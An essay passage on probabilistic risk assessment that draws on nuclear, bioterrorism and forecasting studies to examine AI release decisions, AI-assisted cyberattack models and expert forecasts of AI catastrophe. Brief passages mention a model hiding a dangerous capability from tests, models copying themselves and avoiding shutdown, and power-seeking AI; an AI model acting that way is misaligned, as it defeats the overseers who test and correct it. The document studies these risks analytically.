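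A shared cause can be a mistaken claim as well as a physical event. If several branches of an AI developer's analysis rest on the same claim about its model, an error in that claim can undermine all of them.

### The headline numbers and the Lewis review

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. This was higher than many experts had expected, but the study also found that most melts would probably kill nobody. For 100 reactors together, it estimated the yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteor striking a populated area. It estimated that such probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five.

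The meteor comparison was in the executive summary, the part that politicians and journalists read. After complaints from Congress, the commission asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were in general "greatly understated".

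The reviewers found that the study made the risk look too high by giving operators no credit for improvising, although improvisation had helped at Browns Ferry. The study's weak treatment of common-cause failures probably made the risk look too low. It also lacked data for many branches, and some of its statistical methods were wrong. The reviewers complained that the report was so hard to follow that outsiders could not check it properly.

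*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a reply from the consultancy Science Applications, Inc., argued that the study's risk estimate was most likely 12 times too high and found that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. So even people who thought the study overestimated the risk agreed that it greatly understated the uncertainty.

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless called the method sound and wanted regulators to use it more. One of the seven dissented in a footnote, doubting that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than experience had already established. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. The campaign group WISE International quotes the commission as saying that it "does not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk.

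### Three Mile Island

Two months later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The main cooling equipment failed, an unauthorised maintenance procedure had disabled the backup pumps, and a relief valve stuck open and let coolant escape. Because of misleading instruments, the operators thought the valve was shut, and they turned off pumps that the reactor needed.

The study had got several things right. Earlier safety work concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The study found that in one of the two reactors it examined, small leaks contributed about seven times as much as large ruptures to the chance of a meltdown, and the accident at Three Mile Island involved a small leak. The study had also stressed human error and predicted that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant, which was true of that accident.

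The study had not listed the accident at Three Mile Island, though. Bartel points out that no sequence in the study had operators switching off the pumps because they misread a gauge. The tree branched on whether the pumps would fail, but these pumps were working until someone turned them off. However, the Three Mile Island reactor had a different design from either reactor in the study.

American reactors had run for nearly 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident, so at the study's headline rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt by then was about 2%. At the top of the study's range, it was about 10%. One accident can't establish a rate, but this one fits the reviewers' complaint about the error bars better than it fits the original estimate.

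### How regulators came to use the numbers

Before the study, reactor safety rested on engineering judgement. Designers listed the accidents they considered credible, such as a loss of power or a burst pipe, and showed that the plant would survive each one, but they did not have to estimate how likely each accident was.

The American regulator kept this approach and added probabilities to it. In 1988 it issued a rule on the total loss of alternating current, a danger the study had identified 13 years earlier. A follow-up study in 1990, based on much more operating experience, got similar results and found the plants somewhat safer. A policy statement in 1995 then called for more use of probabilistic methods in all regulatory matters, as far as the data and methods allowed, and a guide in 1998 explained how plants could use them to justify changes to their licences. The plants still had to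 keep several layers of protection, even where a calculation suggested that fewer would do, which is a sensible precaution against causes missing from the tree.

Lewis and colleagues had similarly advised against relying on absolute probabilities without adequate data, but thought that a tree could still show how accidents develop and which ones deserve attention. In the two-valve example, the monthly test would be worth doing even if the figure of 4 in a million were badly wrong.

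They suggested giving bounds where there was too little data for a single number. Some work on AI has taken up the idea. Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation of nuclear methods to AI that gives bands of risk and records the assumptions behind them.

### Bioterrorism and attackers who can see the defences

The reactor study left out sabotage because there was no known good way to estimate its probability. After the attacks of 2001, the US government wanted such estimates anyway. The Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment in 2006. It covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree with well over a dozen steps, including the choice of agent and target and whether the authorities intervened in time. Experts supplied probabilities for the terrorists' choices, which the tree treated as chance events, like pump failures.

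A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, objected to this in 2008. Terrorists can observe defences and pick whatever the defences do not cover, so the probability of each choice depends on what the defender has done. The committee said the department should not base decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the faults.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. An attacker can use agent A, which would kill 1,000 people, or agent B, which would kill 600. Experts think there is a 70% chance that the attacker will use A. The government can afford either a vaccine against A or a detection system that would halve the deaths from either agent.

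| Defence | Deaths if A | Deaths if B | Expected deaths, choice fixed at 70% A | Deaths if the attacker sees the defence and picks the worse agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 600 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Vaccine against A | 100 | 600 | 250 | 600 |
| Detection | 500 | 300 | 440 | 500 |

With fixed probabilities, the vaccine is clearly the better buy. But an attacker who knows about the vaccine will switch to B, which makes detection the better buy. Using the event tree would therefore lead the government to the wrong choice, even though every number in it may have been right when the experts wrote it down.

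The committee suggested replacing the chance branches for terrorists' decisions with models of an attacker pursuing a goal. In such a decision tree, the attacker takes the branch that best serves its aims. In another approach, the defender invests, the attacker sees the investment and chooses what to do, and the defender responds. The analyst looks for the investment that leaves the attacker's best option as weak as possible. Game-theoretic versions cover cases where each side is uncertain about the other.

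Barry Ezell, Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues defended event trees in 2010 as one useful method among several, since no single method was likely to be enough. I think they have a point, because a probability can describe a defender's uncertainty about what an attacker will choose just as well as about whether a pump will fail. Real attackers don't know everything about the defences, and may prefer a weapon they understand to one that would kill more people. The last column of the table assumes an attacker with perfect information and a single aim, and that assumption is also a guess.

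This argument works only if the experts give new probabilities for every defence under consideration. If they expect a vaccine to cut the chance of A from 70% to 20%, the expected deaths are 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 600 = 500, twice the fixed tree's figure. A tree with one set of probabilities can describe the present risk, but the government shouldn't use it to choose between defences.

### A release decision as a game

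*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies the committee's kind of reasoning to the release of an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws. Defenders want such a model so they can fix the flaws first, and attackers want it so they can exploit them. The developer decides who gets it and when.

The developer moves first, and can release the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders alone for a chosen number of weeks, or keep it from both sides. The attacker and defender then race over one or more flaws for 48 weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. The attacker has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, and can then damage unpatched systems every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to work out what it fixed.

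Each side takes one action a week, and each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the side's AI model. The tree therefore still has chance branches, but it also has branches for each side's choice of what to attempt. The tree is solved backwards from the last week, with each side picking its best strategy at every point, assuming the other will do the same. The developer then chooses the release plan with the best result for defenders after subtracting a penalty for each week of delay.

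Landolt and colleagues estimated the success rates by having one language model, GPT-5.1, play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each simulated expert received the same benchmark results and developers' documents, then estimated the chance that each kind of action would succeed within a week with each of five AI models. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the average estimate was 0.22 for finding a flaw and 0.14 for writing an exploit. For its successor in the study, Claude Mythos Preview, the averages were 0.31 and 0.26.

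An action that succeeds with probability *p* each week takes 1/*p* weeks on average. With Opus 4.6, an attacker therefore needs about 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 weeks to produce an exploit. The same arithmetic for both sides, with one week for the defender to ship the patch, gives:

| Who has which model | Attacker's exploit ready | Defender's patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
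| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defender has Mythos Preview, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

If both sides get the better model, both work faster, but the attacker's lead doubles from about 1.5 weeks to 3. If only the defender gets it, the defender moves ahead.

The full game has the same pattern. When both sides moved together from GPT-4o, the weakest of the five models, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defenders' welfare hardly changed (−13.8 to −13.2). When the attacker stayed one model behind, welfare improved to −9.5 and attack frequency fell to 0.26. On these numbers, the capability gap between the two sides matters much more than how capable the models are.

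### Testing the game's answer

To test whether the result depended on the panel's exact figures, Landolt and colleagues drew new success rates at random from the range of the panel's answers and solved the game again. They did this 150 times for each of the four steps from one model to the next. Early access for defenders was the best plan in 80% to 95% of the draws, and that share was highest for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

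The best length of the head start was much less stable. For that last step, the median best length was 12 weeks when the game had one flaw, but the best length was 24 weeks when it had two. The length also depends on the cost of delay. Landolt and colleagues had no data for that cost, so they chose a value that gave the developer a real trade-off. They say the model identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

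The 80% to 95% is also less reassuring than it looks, because the random draws cover disagreement among the five panelists, and all five are the same language model reading the same evidence. If GPT-5.1 misunderstands what a benchmark implies about real attacks, all five will be wrong in the same direction, and more draws won't reveal it. This is the same problem as in the example of the mechanic and the three pumps. The draws also varied each success rate independently, so they would tend to miss an error that raised all the attacker's rates at once.

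Two further assumptions favour early access. The first is that attackers cannot use the new model during the head start, although someone could steal it or a trusted partner could leak it. The second is that no rival releases an equally good model in the meantime. A theft, a leak or a rival release would end the head start that produces the benefit. A developer could add these events as chance branches, which might change the result considerably.

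### Which branches can carry a fixed probability

For any branch, it helps to ask whether its probability would change if attackers learned about the safeguards. A pump is no more likely to fail because the plant has bought a second one, and the weather and accidental errors in a test are similarly unaffected. These branches can be given a fixed probability, provided that it is conditional on earlier events and accounts for shared causes.

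People choose whether to attack, what to attack and which route to take. Once they have chosen, the chance that the attempt succeeds can often be treated as an ordinary probability. Models that break an AI-assisted attack into steps can separate the choices from the chance of success in the same way.

Safeguards against misuse fall in between. In a red-team test, a monitor might miss 20% of malicious conversations. That measurement is valid for attackers who behave like the red team, but the miss rate will rise as attackers learn what the monitor catches and send something else.

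A developer does not always need a full game-theoretic model to account for this. In the invented release decision, the safeguards had a 0.02 chance of failing under vetted access. Closing general access might push attackers to apply for vetted accounts, which would raise that figure. Before any test, vetted release stays within the threshold until the figure reaches 0.05, since 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The developer can then judge whether determined applicants could make the safeguards two and a half times as likely to fail, which is easier than predicting exactly what they will do.

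The decision-maker may sometimes be the AI system. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a fault tree with six conditions that must all hold before a superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe. One is that nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely, which depends on what it wants and what it expects people to do. Yet their diagram uses decision nodes only for precautions that people might take, and treats everything else as a chance event. A developer makes the same simplification if it assumes that a test detects a dangerous capability 90% of the time. That figure is safe to use only if the model isn't trying to hide the capability.

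## Experiments on how people draw and fill in trees

A residual branch can cover gaps like the one Three Mile Island exposed, but somebody has to guess its probability. Psychologists have tested how well people make that guess.

### The car that would not start

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and "all other problems". Most branches listed specific causes, such as corroded battery terminals. Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused.

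Other participants saw a pruned tree without the branches for starting, ignition and mischief. Their instructions warned that the listed categories probably did not cover everything, which was why the tree had a branch for "all other problems". Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures in that branch and 39% in the three that the pruned tree lacked. If students with the pruned tree had noticed what was missing, they should have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put 14% there.

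Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results for students and for professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average:

| Participants | Branches missing from the pruned tree | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the pruned tree | Consistent answer for the pruned tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
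| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Mechanics given the pruned tree moved about 41% of the missing share into "other", while students given the same tree moved only 16%. So it seems a little harsh for Slovic and colleagues to call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. But only 29 mechanics took part, 13 with the full tree and 16 with the pruned one, so the difference between mechanics and students could be chance.

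A second experiment had the same result, and people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures of every kind were less likely. An incomplete tree can therefore lower people's estimates of both the total risk and the residual branch.

The "consistent" answers come from the full-tree group's responses, not from repair records. The experiment can show that the two groups contradict each other, but the full-tree group may have been wrong too.

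### Why people neglect the missing branches

Three things could explain why people underestimate causes left out of a fault tree. They may judge causes by how easily they come to mind, file a missing cause under one of the listed branches, or assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested all three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. They found that relying on ease of recall was a broad problem and that ambiguous categories made it worse. Trust in whoever drew the tree explained none of the effect.

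Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, instead think that people start by giving every branch an equal share of the probability and then adjust too little. The starting share is 14% with seven branches and 25% with four, however much the fourth has to cover. In their experiments, the bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, which is consistent with the mechanics doing better. But leading experts in decision analysis were still susceptible to it.

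The two explanations suggest different remedies. A longer list of branches helps if people forget what they cannot see, but it distorts their estimates if they start from equal shares. For example, they will give too much probability to cyberattacks if a tree has six branches for cyberattacks and one for accidents. A developer can guard against both problems by having people estimate the same risk from several differently drawn trees.

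### What this means for a safety case

Suppose a developer lists the ways its model could cause severe harm, and their combined risk comes to 1 in 10,000 a year. Reviewers then judge what share of the total risk comes from routes that are not on the list. If they say 21.5%, as the mechanics did with the pruned tree, the total is:

0.0001 / (1 − 0.215) ≈ 0.00013

If the correct share is 44.1%, the total is about 0.00018, which is 40% higher. The students' figures for the same pruned tree would give an error of about 60%. Neither error is large compared with the other uncertainties in a safety case.

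However, most of the ways a car can fail to start are well known. With a new AI model, the unlisted routes could make up most of the risk. If their share is 90%, the total is ten times the listed risk, and if it is 99%, a hundred times. Reviewers who cannot tell 90% from 99% can say little about the total, however carefully the developer has estimated the listed branches.

Reviewers could write down their own routes to harm before they see the developer's tree, then count how many are missing from it. Thinking through specific possibilities raises people's probability estimates. In one experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches judged where a fictional missing person might be. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability that the person was outside it. This may have corrected an oversight or produced an overestimate.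 The count of missing routes is probably more useful than the new probability, because it directly tests whether the tree's list of routes is complete.

### Splitting an event into parts

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Adding more detail to the tree had only small effects.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general theory around effects like this. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. An event seems more likely when its description lists its parts, and less likely when the description of the alternative lists its parts. A reviewer asked for the chance that someone misuses a model this year might say 10%. If asked separately about fraud, malware, weapons and all other misuse, the same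 reviewer might give figures that add up to 18%, although the four categories together make up the same event.

The effect is stronger when people estimate probabilities than when they estimate frequencies, such as how many cases in 100. Asking for frequencies may therefore help, but people in the car experiment estimated frequencies and still neglected missing branches.

Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, apply the theory to residual categories. When people judge one possibility against all the others combined, the others seem to have less evidence behind them than if they were listed separately. A reviewer who asks only "will the main safeguard fail, or something else?" will therefore tend to assign "something else" too low a probability.

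Experiments by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found that estimates for the parts sometimes added up to more than the estimate for the whole and sometimes to less. An analyst therefore can't correct for the effect by scaling every split estimate down by a standard amount.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

These experiments concern events that can happen in any of several ways. When an event requires several steps to all happen, splitting it into those steps can lower the estimate instead. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many required steps, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny number.

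His example is a 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance of surviving each stage, his overall chance came to about 2%. Trump won the following year. One surprise does not prove the forecast wrong, but the stages clearly depended on each other. A candidate who survives the first four is much stronger than expected, so the chance of surviving the fifth should be well above 50%.

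People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If an analyst gives 95% to each of ten steps that are actually certain, the product is only 60%. The steps may also not all be necessary, because the same outcome could happen another way. The earlier advice on dams, against adding branches to get a lower estimate, addresses the same weakness.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used six steps to estimate the risk that AI systems seek power and permanently disempower humanity. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives these probabilities for events by 2070:

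| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building AI systems that plan strategically and outperform people at important tasks becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that don't but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
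| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Small changes to the probabilities of the premises have a large effect on the total. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% doubles it from 5% to about 10%, and few people could say with confidence which set of figures is better. If Carlsmith's probabilities were each slightly too low, his 5% could easily be half what it should be.

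Carlsmith partly addresses this problem by making each probability conditional on the earlier premises, so a reader is supposed to imagine a world where those premises have already come true. He also presents the numbers as rough and says he mainly hopes to help people debate the argument productively. These replies are reasonable, but the problem remains, because calling a probability conditional doesn't ensure that anyone has fully imagined that world. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises' probabilities had changed.

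Pessimists can use the same method. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a long debate between people who were worried about AI and people who were not. According to a reader's comment on the institute's summary, the worried group began describing its position with "non-extinction requires many things to go right, some of which seem unlikely". If survival requires six things and each has an 80% chance, the probability of survival is only 26%.

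A developer can test its own tree by having two separate teams calculate the chances of opposite outcomes. The first team lists the steps an attacker needs and multiplies their probabilities to get the chance of harm. The second lists what has to go right for nobody to be harmed and multiplies those probabilities. The two results should add up to 1. If they add up to 0.4, at least one team has made a mistake, and the developer should not quote either figure until it has found the mistake.

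### Finding the forks that matter

A tree can also have well-estimated branches that are of almost no use for predicting the outcome. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tested a method for finding more useful ones. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, by 2100. The interviewers then asked for events that would change this estimate significantly and had at least a 10% chance of happening.

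The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. One was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event happened and if it did not.

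From these figures the researchers calculated each question's value of information. In the release decision earlier, a test had value only if it could change the choice. Here no choice is involved, and the measure is how far the answer can be expected to move a belief. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* gives a version of the formula. Writing C for the event in the question and U for extinction:

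Value = P(C) × d(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × d(P(U | not C), P(U))

d(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The second line measures how far an estimate moves when it changes from p to q, and the first averages that movement over the two possible answers. Dividing the average by the value of being told outright whether extinction will happen, which is the most anyone could learn, gives a percentage.

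Two invented questions show how it works for someone who puts extinction at 1%:

| Chance that the event happens | Extinction estimate if it happens | Extinction estimate if it doesn't | Share of the maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.56% | 9.3% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.95% | 2.9% |

The second event would be far more alarming, but it will almost certainly not happen, so asking about it is less useful.

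McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the 10 AI questions that had the most forecasters on two prediction platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10. The best, about large-scale deaths caused by AI and an ineffectual response, scored 6.34% of the maximum, while the best platform question scored 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among questions with later dates, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

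### What eight forecasters can show

The study gives fairly good evidence that asking people what would change their minds produces better questions than picking popular ones. The comparison was not very demanding, though, because, as McCaslin and colleagues say, forecasting platforms are not trying to find questions that are informative about extinction.

The size of the advantage is much less certain. With only eight forecasters, one person can dominate an average. The top score of 6.34% could result from one forecaster scoring a question at 51% and the other seven scoring it at zero. The forecasters also had to make unusually hard judgments, and made some of them very quickly.

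Inconsistent answers can inflate the scores too. The formula above does not require a forecaster's estimates to agree with each other, and by design it counts a change of mind as information. Suppose a forecaster first puts the probability of extinction at 0.1%, then puts it at 0.2% both if the event happens and if it doesn't. The event makes no difference to their estimate, but the formula gives the question 4.9% of the maximum value. Studies that use this version need to check for such inconsistencies, especially when the probabilities are very small.

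The results for experts are weaker still. The experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems shut people out of ordinary life by 2030 than if they did not. A reader objected that such a warning might reduce the risk by making governments act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had judged each question. In its separate debate project, mostly the same people said that warnings involving many deaths or heavy damage would *lower* their estimate of the risk.

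Both answers may be reasonable. An incident is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it can also cause people to respond. A developer's tree needs to separate these two effects, perhaps with a branch for the incident followed by a branch for the response. Otherwise, two experts who disagree only about how governments will react will seem to disagree about what the incident shows about AI's dangers.

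The forecasters were also predicting how their own opinions would change. When the first questions resolve in 2030, researchers can check whether the forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would, but nobody will know whether the new estimates of extinction risk are right.

### Which questions explained the disagreement

The institute's debate project, an adversarial collaboration, ran for eight weeks in 2023. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, 9 of them superforecasters, and asked both groups to find the questions that divided them. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the typical worried participant 31.

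Neither group's estimate changed much. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the arguments had not caused their changes. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

One of the best questions the Forecasting Research Institute found was whether evaluators such as METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, would find by 2030 that a model could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected one of the top questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress seemed to matter even less.

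The worried group and the sceptics mostly wanted different evidence. Answers to questions about alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would change the worried group's estimates most. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments and cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. A developer that wants its safety case to convince both groups may need a different test for each.

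Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

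These findings do not yet form a tree, because the project did not ask how answers to its questions would combine. A model that seeks power in tests is probably also more likely to be able to copy itself, so two alarming results together might change people's minds much less than the separate answers suggest.

The participants were also arguing about the rest of the century, whereas a developer needs agreement on only one release. In the invented release decision, two assessors who put the chance of a dangerous capability at 5% and 40% would both accept general release after a negative test. After a positive test, their estimates would rise to 19% and 75%. The limit for vetted release is 50%, so they would disagree about whether to allow it.

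## Step-by-step models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

Two assessors who disagree about the total risk of a release may still agree about most of the steps that lead to harm. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI therefore ask experts about one step at a time and use a computer to combine the answers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Criminals already use AI for such attacks. Most of the harm is financial, so every scenario can use US dollars as its unit.

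### The six steps

The analysts start by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. From the 560 possible combinations, they keep the nine that are realistic, have happened often and would probably change if attackers had AI. These range from an amateur diverting a company's invoice payments to a leading state's top unit stealing weapons designs. In one, a ransomware gang of about ten experienced criminals with roughly $1 million in funding locks a small company's files and demands payment.

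Next, they split the scenario into four components: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Multiplying the four gives the expected yearly damage. They break down the chance of success further using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 aims, such as getting into a network. The model includes an aim only if failing at it would end the attack.

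The third step is to set a baseline without AI, using crime statistics, industry reports and past cases. For the ransomware gang, the most likely values are:

| Step | Chance of success, given the steps before | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% | 60% |
| Run their own programs there | 50% | 30% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 21% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 14% |
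| Lock the files | 80% | 11% |
| Get paid | 30% | 3% |

The table leaves out steps that nearly always succeed. About 1 attempt in 30 ends in a payment. An AI that made the first five steps certain would raise that rate about ninefold, to 30%. Raising it further would require getting more victims to pay. The baseline figures are very uncertain. The range for running programs is 20% to 90%, and Murray and colleagues warn that the source material is weak.

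A security expert reviews the baseline. To test this check, the analysts falsified three of twelve probabilities and warned the reviewer that some figures might be false. He objected to all three and could tell whether each was too high or too low, but not by how much. For example, when they changed 50% to 85%, he called the new figure "probably a little high" and suggested 60%.

In the fourth step, the analysts choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for each component. Barrett, Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and measures each one's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people reported for a reward.

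The fifth step links the benchmarks to the branches. Experts assume that a given benchmark task is the hardest an AI can reliably solve and that the attackers have full use of that AI, then estimate the attackers' chance of completing each step of the attack. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating benchmark performance to branch probability. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers and then answer again, without having to agree.

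Finally, a simulation combines everything into a yearly damage estimate. This estimate can support a claim such as "if a model scores above this mark, we are 90% confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year". A developer that has set a limit on damage could then look up the matching score and make it a condition in its safety case.

### From an expert's guess to a yearly loss

For each component, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert's best guess for a step is 40% and they are 90% sure it is between 20% and 65%. The analysts look for a curve that fits these answers. They use the Beta distribution, which covers only values from 0 to 1 and can lean to either side. Its height at a probability *x* is proportional to:

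x^(a−1) × (1 − x)^(b−1)

The curve peaks at (a − 1)/(a + b − 2), and its mean is a/(a + b). With a = 5 and b = 7, the peak is at 0.4 and 90% of the area lies between 0.20 and 0.65, as the expert said. Someone who initially considered every probability equally likely and then saw 4 successes in 10 attempts would arrive at exactly this curve, so the expert is claiming to know about as much as ten attempts would show.

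A three-step chain might look like this:

| Step | Best guess | 90% range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get in | 50% | 27% to 73% | Beta(6, 6) |
| Take control | 40% | 20% to 65% | Beta(5, 7) |
| Get paid | 50% | 27% to 73% | Beta(6, 6) |

Multiplying the best guesses for each step gives an attempt a 10% chance of success. If 100 attackers each make 5 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $200,000, the expected yearly damage is 500 × 0.10 × $200,000 = $10 million.

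Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain that figure is. The computer draws a random value from each curve, perhaps 0.55, 0.30 and 0.60, multiplies them to get 0.099, and records damage of $9.9 million. It repeats this thousands of times. In this example, about 90% of results fall between $3 million and $21 million, with an average of $10.4 million. The full method also varies the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

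If AI raises the number of attackers to 120 and the attempts to 6 each, and raises the chances of success at the first two steps to 60% and 50%, the best guess becomes 720 × 0.15 × $200,000 = $21.6 million, or 2.16 times the baseline. The additional attacks multiply the baseline by 1.44, and the higher chance of success multiplies it by 1.5 (1.44 × 1.5 = 2.16). Barrett, Murray and colleagues divide the increase among its causes by taking logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Here the higher chance of success accounts for about half of the increase, and the extra attackers and the extra attempts for about a quarter each.

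The range of $3 million to $21 million describes uncertainty about average annual damage. Damage in a single year could be far higher, especially if a few attacks cause most of it. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such rare disasters separately. A developer that limits the chance of a severe event, as in the earlier 1 in 2,000 example, would have to do this, because expected damage doesn't show how likely a severe event is.

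### Nine human experts and five simulated ones

Barrett, Murray and colleagues invited 43 security experts, and nine accepted. The experts worked only on the scenario with the ransomware gang and the small company. It had ten components to estimate at five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates twice. The process takes weeks or months.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five security specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. The model also made estimates for the ransomware scenario, which allows a comparison with the human experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%.

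These gaps multiply, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage are each 70% lower, their product is less than 3% of the human figure. The human experts did expect much larger increases in total damage from AI, in some cases more than ten times as large. Agreement on the branches is therefore weak evidence of agreement on the total.

The human answers also had faults. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the baseline, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although their instructions specified that it could also solve all the easier ones.

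The study compares the baseline with the best AI of October 2025 and with a hypothetical AI that has mastered both benchmarks. Models have improved a lot since October 2025, so the second comparison is probably closer to the present. The October 2025 AI raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing (tricking people by email into giving something away) by amateurs. The hypothetical AI would raise expected damage further, but the estimates for it are more uncertain. In the human estimates for ransomware, the average was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results, because a minority of very high values pulled it up.

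The component that contributed most varied by scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, because the simulated experts thought that more attacks would increase the risk of arrest.

Expected damage fell in two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top state units. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall may come from the arithmetic. For quantities without an upper limit, the method uses a stretched Beta distribution, called PERT, whose mean is:

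(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline estimate for yearly attempts has a minimum of 5, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100, which gives a mean of 24. A simulated expert says that AI raises the most likely value to 12, but gives a range of only 8 to 20. The mean drops to 13, even though the expert expects more attacks. Barrett, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow. They call their results illustrative and warn against using them directly for decisions.

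### What a Bayesian network adds

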